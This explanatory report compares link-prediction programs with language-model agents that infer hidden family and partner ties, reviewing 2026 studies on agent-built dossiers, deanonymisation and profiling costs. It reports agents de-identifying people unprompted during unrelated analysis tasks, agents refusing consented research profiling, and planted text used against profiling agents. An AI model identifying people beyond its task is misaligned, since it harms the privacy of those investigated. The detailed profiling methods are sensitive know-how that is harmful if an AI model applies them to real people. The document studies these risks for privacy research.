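Like a program that counts mutual friends, most of these methods give one score to each pair in a fixed set of accounts. They differ in how much the observer needs to know about existing ties.

| Method | Visible friendships needed? | Known ties needed to learn from? |
|---|---|---|
| Crandall's coincidences | No | Yes, to turn a count into a probability |
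| Movement profiles (Backes and colleagues) | No | No, except to test the method |
| Combined posts (Rahman and Backes) | Helpful, but not necessary | Yes |
| Exposed friendships (Thomas and colleagues) | Yes, on a friend's page | No |
| Interactions between friends (Jones and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |

Other evidence can therefore replace visible friendships. This weakens one objection to comparing link prediction with agents, which is that a stranger would rarely have a complete friend list. But the replacement data are also extensive. *walk2friends* needs the check-ins of thousands of other people to build a profile of Ines, and the hashtag scores require knowing how many people in the city use each hashtag.

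The fixed set of accounts is a more lasting restriction, because neither Instagram program could suggest Marek if he had no account. Both programs also start with each post already attached to the right account. Thomas and colleagues searched other people's pages, but even they used only references that Facebook had linked to a particular profile.

The Instagram programs compare what Ines posted with what Marek posted. The cousin's account posted the caption in the wedding album, so it would not affect the score for Ines and Marek.

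## How a language-model agent reaches a claim about a relationship

An AI agent looks for a page that states a relationship, such as a cousin's captioned wedding album, or for several pages that together imply one. It doesn't need a score for every pair of people, and it can name someone who wasn't on any list of candidates.

### From a name to a written claim

Hanna Berg and Jonas Weller are an invented sister and brother. Hanna teaches music in a small town and uses her husband's surname. Jonas is an architect in a distant city. Neither mentions the other online, and they have no visible friends in common. When their mother died, the local newspaper printed a death notice that named her surviving daughter, Hanna Berg, and son, Jonas Weller.

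Suppose someone asks an agent whether Hanna has any brothers or sisters. The agent starts from her name and finds pages that might be about her. It then matches identities, keeping the pages about this Hanna Berg and discarding those about other women with the same name. From the remaining pages it extracts statements about people, including the one in the notice. It infers that Hanna and Jonas are siblings because they had the same mother, although the notice doesn't call them siblings. It looks for confirmation and works out which Jonas Weller is the right one. Finally, it writes down the claim and the evidence. The steps often overlap. For example, if the agent learns late in the process that Hanna's maiden name was Weller, it may return to pages it had discarded.

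A scoring program would almost certainly miss this pair. Hanna and Jonas share no friends, so common neighbours, Jaccard and Adamic/Adar would all give them zero, and they live and work in different places, so homophily would not help much either. The agent needs only one page, but if nobody had published a notice, it might have nothing to read. A scoring program can rank a pair nobody has written about if it has their friend lists. However, a reader can open the agent's page and check the claim, which is not possible with a score of 0.98 alone.

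Paleka and colleagues tested agents on questions about the families and relationships of real volunteers. Other work from 2026 tested single steps of the process, measuring either traits of one person or whether an agent could tell whose record it was looking at. That work did not measure how often an agent correctly finds a tie between two named people.

### Inferring traits from a user's posts

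*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a system can infer about a person from what they post under a pseudonym. In the paper's system, one language-model agent plans, a second collects the user's posts, a third infers personal details, and a fourth resolves contradictions and removes duplicates. Each detail comes with supporting evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

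The researchers ran the system on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. It inferred about 86 details per user, and 19% of all details concerned relationships. Each relationship detail was a fact about one person, such as having lost a father at a young age. In one of the paper's examples, a user mentions a song that she played while breastfeeding. The child's name is masked, and the system infers that the user is a mother. This shows that a tie exists and what kind it is, but not who the other person is. The equivalent for Hanna would be "has a brother", without naming Jonas.

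The accuracy of these details is harder to judge, because the researchers had no record of the true answers for Reddit users. Two of them checked a random 1,000 details by hand and agreed with every one that had a confidence score of 4 or 5, which was 98% of the total. This shows that the details followed from the posts, but if a user had lied about being married, the system and the checkers would have made the same mistake.

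Accuracy was lower when the researchers could check the details against other information. Using GPT-4, the system got 88% of details right for 20 academics on Twitter and 90% for 100 doctoral students, judged against the users' own homepages and professional profiles. The researchers also tested it on 300 synthetic users, whose comments language models had written to fit preset profiles. For these users, 94% of details with a confidence score of 5 were right, compared with 86% of those with a score of 4. The synthetic comments contain no explicit clues, so they may be harder to interpret than real ones.

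The system correctly identified the relationship status of 89.6% of the synthetic users with GPT-4 and 92.5% with GPT-5, a model from August 2025. An earlier method that gave a language model all the text at once scored 79.2% and 81.5%. This test is the closest that Du and colleagues came to testing relationships, but the system only had to choose among preset categories. A guess therefore had a fair chance of being right, whereas a guess at the name of Hanna's brother would have almost no chance.

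They also replaced a random 10% of each synthetic user's comments with other users' comments, much as an agent might mistake a few of somebody else's pages for its target's. Accuracy on relationship status fell only from 89.6% to 88.2%, presumably because the other 90% of the comments still pointed to the right answer. The claim about Hanna and Jonas depends on a single notice, so no other evidence would offset such a mistake.

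The scoring used by Du and colleagues partly produces their reassuring finding that users who disclose sensitive information tend to reveal less about who they are. The researchers ranked ten types of detail by sensitivity and by how easily they identify someone, and the two rankings run in nearly opposite directions. Secrets, for example, rank first for sensitivity and last for identification. Someone who writes mostly about secrets will therefore get a high average for sensitivity and a low one for identification, whatever else they do to protect their identity.

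### Combining weak clues from several posts

Often a fact can be inferred only from several posts together. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with 50 synthetic social media users, who had 500 posts and 1,569 images between them. A language model invented 28 facts about each user, then planned posts containing clues to some of them. The posts revealed 781 facts in all, and 63% of these required combining clues from at least two posts.

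The researchers' agent, Argus, treats a guess as tentative while the evidence is ambiguous. If a post shows a place name that exists in several cities, Argus records the possible location but leaves it out of the user's profile until other evidence points to one city. It also records which post or outside source each piece of evidence came from. An agent could likewise treat the name Jonas Weller as a clue that fits several people until other evidence narrows it down.

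Peng and colleagues measured the share of leaked facts that an agent got at least roughly right. They also calculated an exposure score, which gives more credit for specific and sensitive facts:

exposure score = (g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + …) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Here g is the specificity of the agent's answer, from 0 (wrong or missing) to 1 (fully specific), and s is the sensitivity of the fact, from 1 to 5. Suppose a user's posts leak a home address (s = 4) and a hobby (s = 1). The agent gets the hobby exactly right (g = 1) but finds only the city of the address, which might score g = 0.5. Its exposure score is then (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.6.

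| Version | Facts at least roughly right | Exposure score | Exposure score for facts that need several posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with the same tools | 63% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Argus without its record of evidence | 63% | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Argus without verification | 74% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Full Argus | 71% | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The record of evidence mattered most for facts that had to be inferred from several posts. Without it, Argus did no better on those facts than the single agent. Some of the full system's advantage may come from extra computation, since it made about 46 language-model calls per user, compared with about eight for the single agent.

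Without verification, Argus got more facts roughly right, but its answers were less specific. Peng and colleagues conclude that verification keeps weak guesses out of the profile. That is plausible, but neither measure can fully show it, because both cover only facts that the posts leaked. An agent would lose no points for inventing a brother for a user whose posts contained no evidence of one, though this would be a serious error for someone who wants to know whether Hanna has a brother.

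Family members and marital status are two of the 28 facts, but Peng and colleagues give no separate results for them. The family entry for one sample user records only that she lives with her parents and a brother. The test therefore covers facts about a person's family but not who the relatives are. It was also designed to include clues from which an agent could in principle work out every leaked fact, whereas real siblings may have left none.

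### Deciding who is who

To use the notice, the agent has to work out which people the two names refer to. Accuracy at this step is hard to measure. Lermen and colleagues explain that researchers don't want to expose people who are really anonymous, and couldn't confirm the answers if they did. So they found people who had publicly linked their own accounts, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and tested whether language models could match the accounts again.

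In one test, an agent received edited descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and searched the web to identify them. It correctly identified 226 (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for most of the others, so 90% of its answers were right.

In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A program first turned a summary of each account into an embedding (a list of numbers) and found the 100 Hacker News accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile. Language models then compared the details, chose the most likely match and checked it, or gave no answer. The table shows the share of profiles that each method matched correctly when the researchers set the cutoff so that 90% or 99% of its answers were right.

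| Method | Matched at 90% precision | Matched at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method using set categories such as city and employer | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity of embeddings only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings, then comparison by language models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The similarity search works much like link prediction, since it scores every pair of accounts and ranks them. It produced good shortlists but was poor at picking the right account with confidence. Most of the improvement at 99% precision came from having language models read the candidates' details. The combined method also worked well with more candidates. At 90% precision, it matched 68% of profiles when choosing from 1,000 accounts and 55% when choosing from 89,000.

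Everyone in these tests had linked their accounts openly, so they were probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that the share of people found may be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar elsewhere, so an answer is likely to be right in any setting. That conclusion does not follow, because if the rate of wrong guesses stays the same while correct matches fall, a smaller share of answers will be right. The web agent named the wrong person for about 7% of users. If that rate held among more careful users but the agent correctly identified only 20% of them, just 73% of its answers would be right. The argument is much stronger at the strict cutoff, where wrong matches were only about 0.5% of profiles. Even if correct matches fell from 45% to 5%, about 92% of answers would still be right.

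Every LinkedIn profile in the larger test also had a matching account, but Jonas may have no online profile, in which case the agent should decline to pick one. Lermen and colleagues studied this problem with Reddit histories split in two, adding users whose other half was missing. They estimate that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the method could still find about 9% of the available matches at 90% precision, though estimates for such rare matches are unreliable.

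Matching worked much better when there was more shared detail. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, they found 3% of those with one film in common between the two halves and 48% of those with at least ten, again at 90% precision. A death notice may give only a name and a town, but it gives real names, which the researchers had removed from their test accounts. Their success rates therefore don't reliably predict how often an agent would find the right Jonas.

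In the test of the web agent, the agent could use known relationships as clues to a user's identity. The researchers left the names of people connected to each user in the descriptions because they reasoned that these names alone would not identify the user. In Hanna's case, the agent instead needs to identify people before it can establish a tie between them.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether agents could identify someone from even less information. They took the film ratings of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users and gave an agent a few ratings from one of them, with some of the scores and dates slightly altered. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a specialised algorithm from 2008, depending on its settings, and 53% for Claude 4.5. With four ratings, GPT-5 found 95% of users and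 Claude 4.5 found 97%, while the algorithm found at most 92%. With eight, all three were right at least 97% of the time.

The researchers also gave agents with web access real records that contained no names. They chose 40 search histories from a large set that AOL released in 2006, picking ones that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. The agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. It identified one person from 30 anonymised ChatGPT conversations. These results show that agents can identify people from such records, but not how often, because the researchers chose promising records and did not know how many of the people were identifiable.

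Agents sometimes identified people without being asked. Ko and colleagues created pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both. When asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. An instruction to protect privacy cut this to 7% or less, but the agents then completed less of the legitimate work. An agent asked to summarise Hanna's career might likewise connect her to the notice, although the experiment did not test such an open-ended task.

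The tables contained no near-duplicates, meaning different people who share most of their details. This gap is important for family ties because relatives are often near-duplicates. A father and son may have the same name, address and profession. If Jonas's father was also an architect called Jonas Weller, an agent could easily mistake a page about one for a page about the other and report Hanna's father as her brother.

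### How far the notice supports the claim

The notice is nearly decisive evidence that a Hanna Berg and a Jonas Weller are siblings, though it could list a stepchild as a son or daughter. But the question was about a particular music teacher, and the answer may name a particular architect. The claim is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that these are the same two people named in the notice.

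Suppose there is a 95% chance that the teacher is the Hanna in the notice and a 90% chance that the architect is the Jonas. If the two matches are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. If they are not independent, the chance is still between 85% and 90%. Weaker claims need fewer matches, so they are less likely to be wrong.

| Claim | Matches that must be right | Probability |
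|---|---|---|
| The teacher has a brother called Jonas Weller | Hanna's | 95% |
| The architect has a sister called Hanna Berg | Jonas's | 90% |
| The teacher and the architect are siblings | Both | About 86% |

Longer chains of inference are less reliable. If the claim also depended on a third independent match with a 90% chance of being right, its probability of being true would fall to 77%. A claim can therefore be fairly doubtful even when each step seems well supported.

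Now suppose the agent finds the notice on five websites, four of which copied the text from the newspaper. If a notice gets a relationship like this wrong one time in 20, all five will still be wrong one time in 20, because the copies repeat any error in the original. Five people writing independently would all be wrong only about once in 3.2 million times. A faithful copy is just as likely to appear whether the original is right or wrong, so under Bayes' rule it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

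An agent can reduce this problem by recording where each piece of evidence came from and merging duplicates, as Argus does. Copies are easy to recognise if they use the same words, but harder if a family-tree website has turned the notice into a diagram or a local historian has retold it without giving a source.

Even five independent notices could prove only that some Hanna Berg has a brother called Jonas Weller, not that she is the teacher or he is the architect. An interview in which the architect says that his mother ran a bakery would be more useful, if the notice says the same about the woman who died. If such an interview is ten times as likely to exist when he is the right Jonas, finding it raises the odds on that match from 9:1 to 90:1, or about 99%. The probability that the teacher and the architect are siblings then rises from 86% to 94%. Equally strong evidence about Hanna would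 raise it only to about 90%, because that match was already more certain.

The interview counts as new evidence only if the agent has not already used it. If the agent used the bakery to pick this architect from several men called Jonas Weller, the 90% already includes that detail, and counting it again would make the claim look stronger than it is.

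## How well agents find family and partner ties in tests on real people

Hanna and Jonas are invented, and so are the probabilities in their case. Measuring how often an agent is right about real families requires people who know their own family ties and agree to be investigated. Two groups recruited such people in 2026. Paleka and colleagues asked an agent and professional investigators about volunteers' relatives and partners. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted correct facts of all kinds, including relationships.

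### Dossiers that volunteers read about themselves

Paleka and colleagues built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers ran it on about 140 people who gave informed consent. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The researchers have withheld the agent because of the risk of misuse.

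The Russian news report *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026) adds that the agent started with a name and enough detail to tell the person apart from namesakes. It still had to identify the relatives by itself, but its task was easier than in Hanna's case, where the agent also had to work out which Hanna Berg the notice meant. The agent in this study could also use commercial databases, so the observer is a stranger willing to pay for data but without access to closed government or company systems.

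Of the 140 or so volunteers, 89 read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. On average, they rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10. About 80% found at least one item that they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and the median reader found 11 surprising items. The median reader guessed that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable, and 12% doubted that even a specialist could do it. The information could seriously harm them or people close to them, according to 27% of the readers.

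About 50 volunteers are missing from these figures. People with a thin or dull dossier may have been less likely to finish it, which would exaggerate the results. But even if none of the missing volunteers would have found anything surprising, about half of the whole group did.

The accuracy rating is harder to apply to relationships. Readers can easily spot a false statement about a sister, but a dossier that correctly names one sister and misses two brothers contains no false statements. Readers may also be unable to judge some claims about their own families, such as a claim that they have a half-sibling they have never heard of.

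### What was hidden in the most striking cases

Paleka and colleagues describe several finds that surprised the volunteers. In one dossier, the agent reported that a volunteer's relationship with their current partner might go back to 2017, and that one with an ex-partner had lasted from 2017 to 2019. The volunteer confirmed that this "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". In another, the agent linked a volunteer to their father, a colonel, although the connection was unpublicised. It also discovered that a third volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home years earlier, which the volunteer called "something most of my friends don't know about me". Antipov mentions a fourth dossier, which included a relative in a psychiatric institution.

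Only the case of the colonel clearly involves a hidden tie in the sense that matters for link prediction, because there the agent established that a tie existed, what kind it was and who the other person was. In the case of the affair, the damaging information was that two relationships overlapped in time. The volunteer's friends could have known about both, and a program that perfectly predicted both ties would still have missed the infidelity unless it also worked out when each relationship took place. In the case of the man whose father disappeared, the secret was what had happened to the father.

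These cases show that agents can uncover things about relationships that a list of predicted ties would leave out. They are much weaker evidence of how often agents find hidden ties, because the researchers selected them for being surprising. The paper reports that the agent "occasionally" recovers evidence of affairs and hidden relatives, so a dossier on Ines would probably not reveal an affair even if she were having one.

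### Eighty-eight questions for agents and investigators

To measure a success rate, Paleka and colleagues wrote a fixed set of 88 questions in advance about seven volunteers, covering family ties, romantic relationships, where they lived and other details of their lives. The agent and three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, tried to answer them. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. The figures below are from 爱范儿.

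| Who answered | Average cost per volunteer | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Professional investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

At the investigators' rates, $70 pays for a little under an hour of work. According to Antipov, the agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. The investigators were free to use AI, so their 55% may be higher than they would have managed without it.

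The agent's later answers cost much more than its early ones. There were between 12 and 13 questions per volunteer, so the first 55% came to about seven correct answers for $16, or a little over $2 each. Raising the score to 78% added about three more for another $54, or almost $19 each, which was still less than the roughly $41 per correct answer for an investigator. A relationship that somebody has hidden is likely to be among the harder ones to find, so the price of the early answers is a poor guide to what finding it would cost.

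With only seven volunteers, each accounted for about 14 percentage points of the total if the questions were divided evenly, so two people on whom the agent did unusually well could explain most of its 23-point lead. The large number of questions does not solve this, because the agent tends to do similarly well on different questions about the same person. Questions about parents, siblings and partners may all be easy if the person's family posts a lot online, or all hard if the person has a very common name.

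Unusually, the investigators also could not interview anyone, visit places or use some sources that exist only offline. These methods probably matter more for relationships than for most other subjects. A neighbour may know who lives with Ines, for example, and a visit to her street might settle the question in an afternoon. The comparison is therefore a fair test of online research, which is what an agent does, but it doesn't show that agents are better at finding partners than a detective who can also work in person. However, agents can produce dossiers in bulk, while nobody could send a detective to the homes of ten thousand people.

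The volunteers differ from the people an observer would most want to investigate, because anyone desperate to keep a relationship secret has a good reason not to sign up for such a study. Such people may also have left fewer traces, in which case the agent would do worse on them. The volunteer with the affair took part despite having a secret, but believed it was safe.

### What a score of 78% leaves out

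The 78% combines relatives and partners with addresses and other biographical details. Finding a home address takes quite different evidence from identifying a half-sister, so the agent could be well above its average on one and well below it on the other. The 78% is therefore not the chance of finding a hidden partner, even for these seven people.

The score also counts only correct answers. The other 22% could be wrong answers, questions the agent left blank, or a mixture. The error rate among the answers it gave could therefore be anywhere from zero to 22%, a large difference for anyone who relies on the agent or is investigated by it.

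A more basic difficulty is that an agent may be asked to find Hanna's brother when she has none. Suppose an observer has an agent look for half-siblings of 1,000 people, 50 of whom have one they never mention. Assume, generously, that the agent finds 78% of these, or 39. How far the observer can trust its reports then depends on how often it names a half-sibling for the 950 people who have none.

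| How often the agent invents a half-sibling | False reports | Share of all reports that are right |
|---|---|---|
| For 1% of the 950 | About 10 | 80% |
| For 3% | About 29 | 58% |
| For 10% | 95 | 29% |

The agent finds 39 of the 50 in every row, so a test limited to people with half-siblings would give it the same score each time. To tell the rows apart, testers need to include many questions whose right answer is "none" and report the agent's results on them separately. Rare ties cause the same problem in link prediction, where they make a high AUC misleading. Checking the page the agent cites helps only if the reader can recognise a page about the wrong family.

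### Errors, including a cat

Nearly all of the readers, 97%, found at least one error in their dossier. This sounds worse than it is. Antipov reports that in a close check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be settled either way. The two results fit together because the dossiers are long. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a dossier with n claims contains at least one false claim is

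1 − 0.97ⁿ

which reaches 97% at 115 claims. A dossier of 12,800 words could easily contain more than that.

The 3% is an average over every kind of claim, and many claims in a dossier are probably easy, such as a job title copied from an employer's page. Suppose a dossier makes 300 claims, of which nine are false and 20 concern family or partners. If the errors are spread evenly, fewer than one of those 20 is wrong. If three of the nine errors concern family or partners, 15% of those 20 claims are wrong, though the overall rate is still 3%.

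Agents may well be less accurate about relationships than they are on average, because a claim about a tie depends on identifying two people correctly. 爱范儿 describes one such error. A volunteer's family had created a Facebook account for their cat, and the agent reported the cat as the volunteer's sister.

The mistake is understandable. The account did belong to the family, so the agent had sound evidence of a close connection, but it mistook a pet for a person. A link-prediction program might well have made the same mistake, since a pet that is Facebook friends with a whole household has many common neighbours with each member. The program would have scored the pair as a likely tie, which would have been correct as a prediction about the friendship network.

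Other errors were more serious. The agent wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end someone's career. Volunteers thought 13% of the false statements they assessed could do significant harm, which would be about one in a dossier with nine false claims. A stranger reading the dossier couldn't tell which claim it was, and might trust it more because so much of the rest was true. A false claim of an affair would be especially hard for its target to disprove.

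### The girlfriend who did not exist

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether a person can mislead the agent by planting false information. According to 爱范儿, they tried this with one volunteer, making small changes that they could undo later. They thanked an invented girlfriend in a research paper's acknowledgements, changed the volunteer's birth year and home town on a social platform, and slightly shifted the dates of an internship on LinkedIn.

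The agent compared its sources and noted in the final dossier that the volunteer appeared to be deliberately obscuring some details. Only the girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking, which would be $5 on a typical $100 dossier.

This is the closest the study comes to asking about a tie that doesn't exist, and the agent handled it well. One probable reason is that a real girlfriend usually leaves more than one trace. If the only evidence for her is a line in an acknowledgement, with no photograph, friend or shared event to support it, she is less likely to be real. The same reasoning could mislead an agent about Ines and Marek. They have taken care to leave no traces, so a single genuine mention of them as a couple might look as suspicious as the invented girlfriend did.

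A test on one volunteer can't establish that decoys never work. The agent could notice the contradictions because it had plenty of accurate information to compare the decoys with. It would have much less for someone with only three or four genuine traces online, and a decoy prepared over several years, with photographs and other people's cooperation, would be harder to catch than a line in a paper. Still, adding a fictional partner doesn't change the pages that mention the real one, and the result is consistent with Waniek and colleagues' simulations of friend lists, in which adding false contacts protected a hidden tie less than removing real ones.

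### Counting facts for under three dollars

IcebergExplorer, the agent in *Profiling for Pennies*, is much cheaper than the one that wrote the dossiers, and it looks for facts of all kinds. Chen and colleagues sort these facts into three tiers by how much work it takes to find them.

- **Direct identifiable information** is stated outright and turns up in an ordinary search, such as a name, an email address or a link to a profile.
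- **Contextually inferred information** is implied by a single source. In their example, a language model works out a blogger's city and rough age from a post that mentions neither.
- **Aggregated mosaic information** appears in no single source and emerges only when someone combines several.

Relationships can belong to any of the tiers. A page on which Hanna names her brother would be in the first. The death notice, which only implies that Hanna and Jonas are siblings, is in the second. An affair that someone can discover only by comparing two sets of dates from different pages is in the third. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who considered exposure more invasive the deeper the tier but disagreed widely about whether investigating public information is a violation at all.

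The main test used 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, who all consented. The agent received each person's name and main affiliation. Researchers then checked by hand every fact it reported, and human experts investigated the same people for comparison. The table's counts of correct and wrong facts come from multiplying the paper's averages and rounding the results.

| Investigator | Facts per person | Share correct | Correct | Wrong | Minutes per person |
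|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 89 | 7 | 21 |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 80 | 21 | 14 |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 15 | 0 | 18 |

The paper's main claim is more than 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, but the cost figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes. GPT-4o met the accuracy and time figures but refused to investigate 30% of the people. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so a current agent would probably find more family and partner ties.

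Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent surpasses human experts. It found more facts, but the experts reported about one every 70 seconds and made no mistakes, so some of the difference may reflect how long a person takes to check and write down a fact rather than what they can discover. The investigators hired by Paleka and colleagues are the better comparison because they had about four hours per person and specific questions to answer. For someone who wants to know one thing, such as whether Ines has a partner, a single reliable answer is more useful than 89 correct facts about her publications and employers.

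The 93% figure is the test's precision. The test did not measure recall, which would require a complete list of everything that public sources reveal about a person, and nobody has one. Even an agent that found everything on such a list would miss relationships that left no public evidence.

### What the facts included about relationships

The facts IcebergExplorer found included sensitive details about people's professional and personal relationships, according to Chen and colleagues. The agent also checked who appeared in photographs to confirm relationships. In one example from the deepest tier, it combined individually harmless posts to work out a participant's weekly journey between two cities, where the family home was and roughly how wealthy the participant was. The participant confirmed all of this and was shocked by it. The result reveals a good deal about a family relationship without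 identifying the other people in it.

The overall accuracy of 93% is a poor guide to accuracy on relationships, because accuracy varied widely between categories of fact. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it ranged from 59% to 100%. It also depended on the model. In one category, Gemini was right 98% of the time and GPT-4o 100%, but GPT-4.1 only 21%.

A second test used 30 volunteers with a wider range of ages and occupations, who checked the results themselves. The agent, this time using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. This suggests that the method also works on people who lack the long public records of computer scientists. But the same model was right only 79% of the time in the first test, and ordinary volunteers are probably not easier to investigate than academics. Some of the difference may be due to who checked the facts. Volunteers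 know things about themselves that a researcher cannot verify, and they may also be more willing to accept a claim that is nearly right.

The volunteers confirmed only 70% of the web addresses and 60% of the photographs, so a correct fact can come with a page that does not support it or no longer exists. An observer who wants to be sure of a relationship has to check the source. The paper does not separately test whether agents can use photographs to confirm that two people are a couple, but a four in ten chance that the picture is wrong would undermine that confirmation.

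### Refusals, planted text and deletion

Whether a stranger can get these results also depends on whether the model agrees to help. In the main test by Chen and colleagues, Gemini's own research mode refused to investigate any of the 30 people, while several other commercial systems refused none. 爱范儿 reports that in the study by Paleka and colleagues, 42% of participants thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people and 14% thought they should usually help.

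Chen and colleagues added a standing instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks. It blocked about 7% of the requests at one stage of the process with GPT-4o and no other requests. They also tested text that a person could plant on their own page, either to distract the agent from its task or to feed it false data. This worked at most 0.23% of the time. The planted data failed much as the invented girlfriend did, but this test measured whether the agent would extract a falsehood at all, not whether it would recognize one as false after checking.

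Removing the source was more effective. The researchers used the agent's reports to help several volunteers request the deletion of pages, and both the pages and their copies came down. But 75% of the volunteers had found information that someone else had published without their consent, and all of them said it was outside their control. Marek can ask the cousin to take down the wedding album if he knows the caption is there.

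## Comparing the data that each method can reach

Anyone who finds the wedding album can read its caption, but far fewer people could get the data behind the best-known link-prediction results, such as the friendships of 1.3 million Facebook users or a telephone company's call records. Those results apply to a stranger's agent only if it can get similar data, and platforms have made that harder over the past decade.

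### What six observers can see

| Observer | Friendship data | Other evidence of ties | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Every recorded friendship, including those users hide from each other | Private messages, profile views, uploaded address books | Life outside the platform |
| Someone with a released network | Every tie in the file | Sometimes age, town or school | Names, and anything newer than the file |
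| A crawler of public friend lists | Open lists only | Little, unless it also copies posts | Ties between people who both hide their lists |
| A stranger's agent | The few lists it can open | Search results, news, public registers, other people's posts, paid look-up services | Private messages and most friend lists |
| An app with phone permissions | The user's address book | Photographs, calendar, location | Whom the contacts know |
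| An assistant connected to its user's accounts | Everyone the user writes to | The text of emails and messages | Whom those people know |

The platform's data extends well beyond its own members. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the most popular social media apps (YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and WhatsApp) all collected contacts, locations and photographs in early 2026. Facebook and Instagram also collected calendars.

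A phone app or connected assistant can access one person's ties in detail but little of the network around them. Ines's address book, for example, shows that she has saved numbers for Tomas and Petra, but not whether they know each other. An app that reads only her address book therefore can't usefully count common neighbours. Once thousands of people install the app, their address books form a network in which it can count them.

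The assistant can often read about a relationship directly instead of inferring it. AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) describes people using agents to organise their emails and texts. If Ines uses one, it has probably read Marek's messages to her.

### How outsiders lost access to friend lists

Until 2015, a Facebook app could ask a user for data about their friends as well as themselves. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data this way on people who had not used the app themselves but "simply had friends who did," according to Quartz's *Social networks put your privacy at risk*. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would stop the practice, and existing apps lost access a year later. Since then, an app has been able to see only a user's friends who also use it.

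Some research still assumes that Facebook's API (an interface through which outside programs request data) is open. Wu and colleagues (2025), for example, describe an attacker who uses it to collect public friendships and then infers the private ones. The attack remains realistic for someone who already has a released network. For an outsider starting today, getting the network would be the hardest part.

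Twitter was open for longer. *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (Garcia, Goel and colleagues, 2018) used its API to collect up to 3,200 messages from each of almost 70,000 accounts. Twitter, now called X, ended free access in 2023, and Reddit began charging heavy users of its data the same year. These changes affect link prediction more than they affect agents. A scoring program needs thousands of people's ties, but an agent investigating Ines may need only a few pages, which it can often read through a search engine or an ordinary browser.

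Default settings also limit what a stranger can see. LinkedIn shows a member's connections only to other connections. On Instagram, any logged-in user can see whom a public account follows, but a private account shows this only to approved followers. Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16 in 2021 and for users under 18 in 2024.

Many people also hide their friend lists by choice. *Facebook Users Have Become Much More Private* (Dey, Jelveh and Ross, 2012) followed a large sample of users in New York City. The share who hid their lists rose from 17.2% in March 2010 to 52.6% in June 2011. The figures are old and cover one city, but they show how quickly a crawler can lose access to friend lists.

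### Why a hidden list can be partly rebuilt

Hiding a friend list conceals a friendship from a crawler only if the friend hides theirs too. If people decide independently and a share q of them hide their lists, a share q² of friendships is hidden from the crawler. That is 3% of friendships at the 2010 rate and 28% at the 2011 rate. At the 2011 rate, someone who hid their own list and had 200 friends would still appear on about 95 of those friends' lists.

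By the same calculation, if Ines and Marek both hid their friend lists, about five of their eleven mutual friends would still have open lists that include them both. The chance that none would is less than 0.1%. An open list also shows how many friends its owner has, which is needed to calculate the Adamic/Adar score.

In practice, people don't decide independently whether to hide their friend lists. A group of security researchers may all hide theirs, while a family may all leave theirs open, so some hidden lists are easy to rebuild and others almost impossible. The observer also has to work out whose lists to open, because no index shows everyone who has listed Ines as a friend. *SocialSpy* (2014) tried to find such people on Facebook through groups, pictures and other material that users had often left public. Each further restriction on this material makes candidates harder to find, even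 if the friends' own lists stay open.

### Two officials' payment contacts

The American payment app Venmo shows how much a public contact list can reveal. In May 2021, reporters at BuzzFeed News found President Joe Biden's account in less than ten minutes. Through his contacts, and their contacts, the reporters found members of his family and White House officials. At the time, users could make their payments private but could not hide their contacts. Within weeks, Venmo added a setting to hide them.

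In March 2025, WIRED found an account in the name of Michael Waltz, then the US national security adviser, with a public list of hundreds of contacts, including other senior officials and journalists. The option to hide such a list had existed for almost four years by then, but it does little for someone who doesn't know that the list is public.

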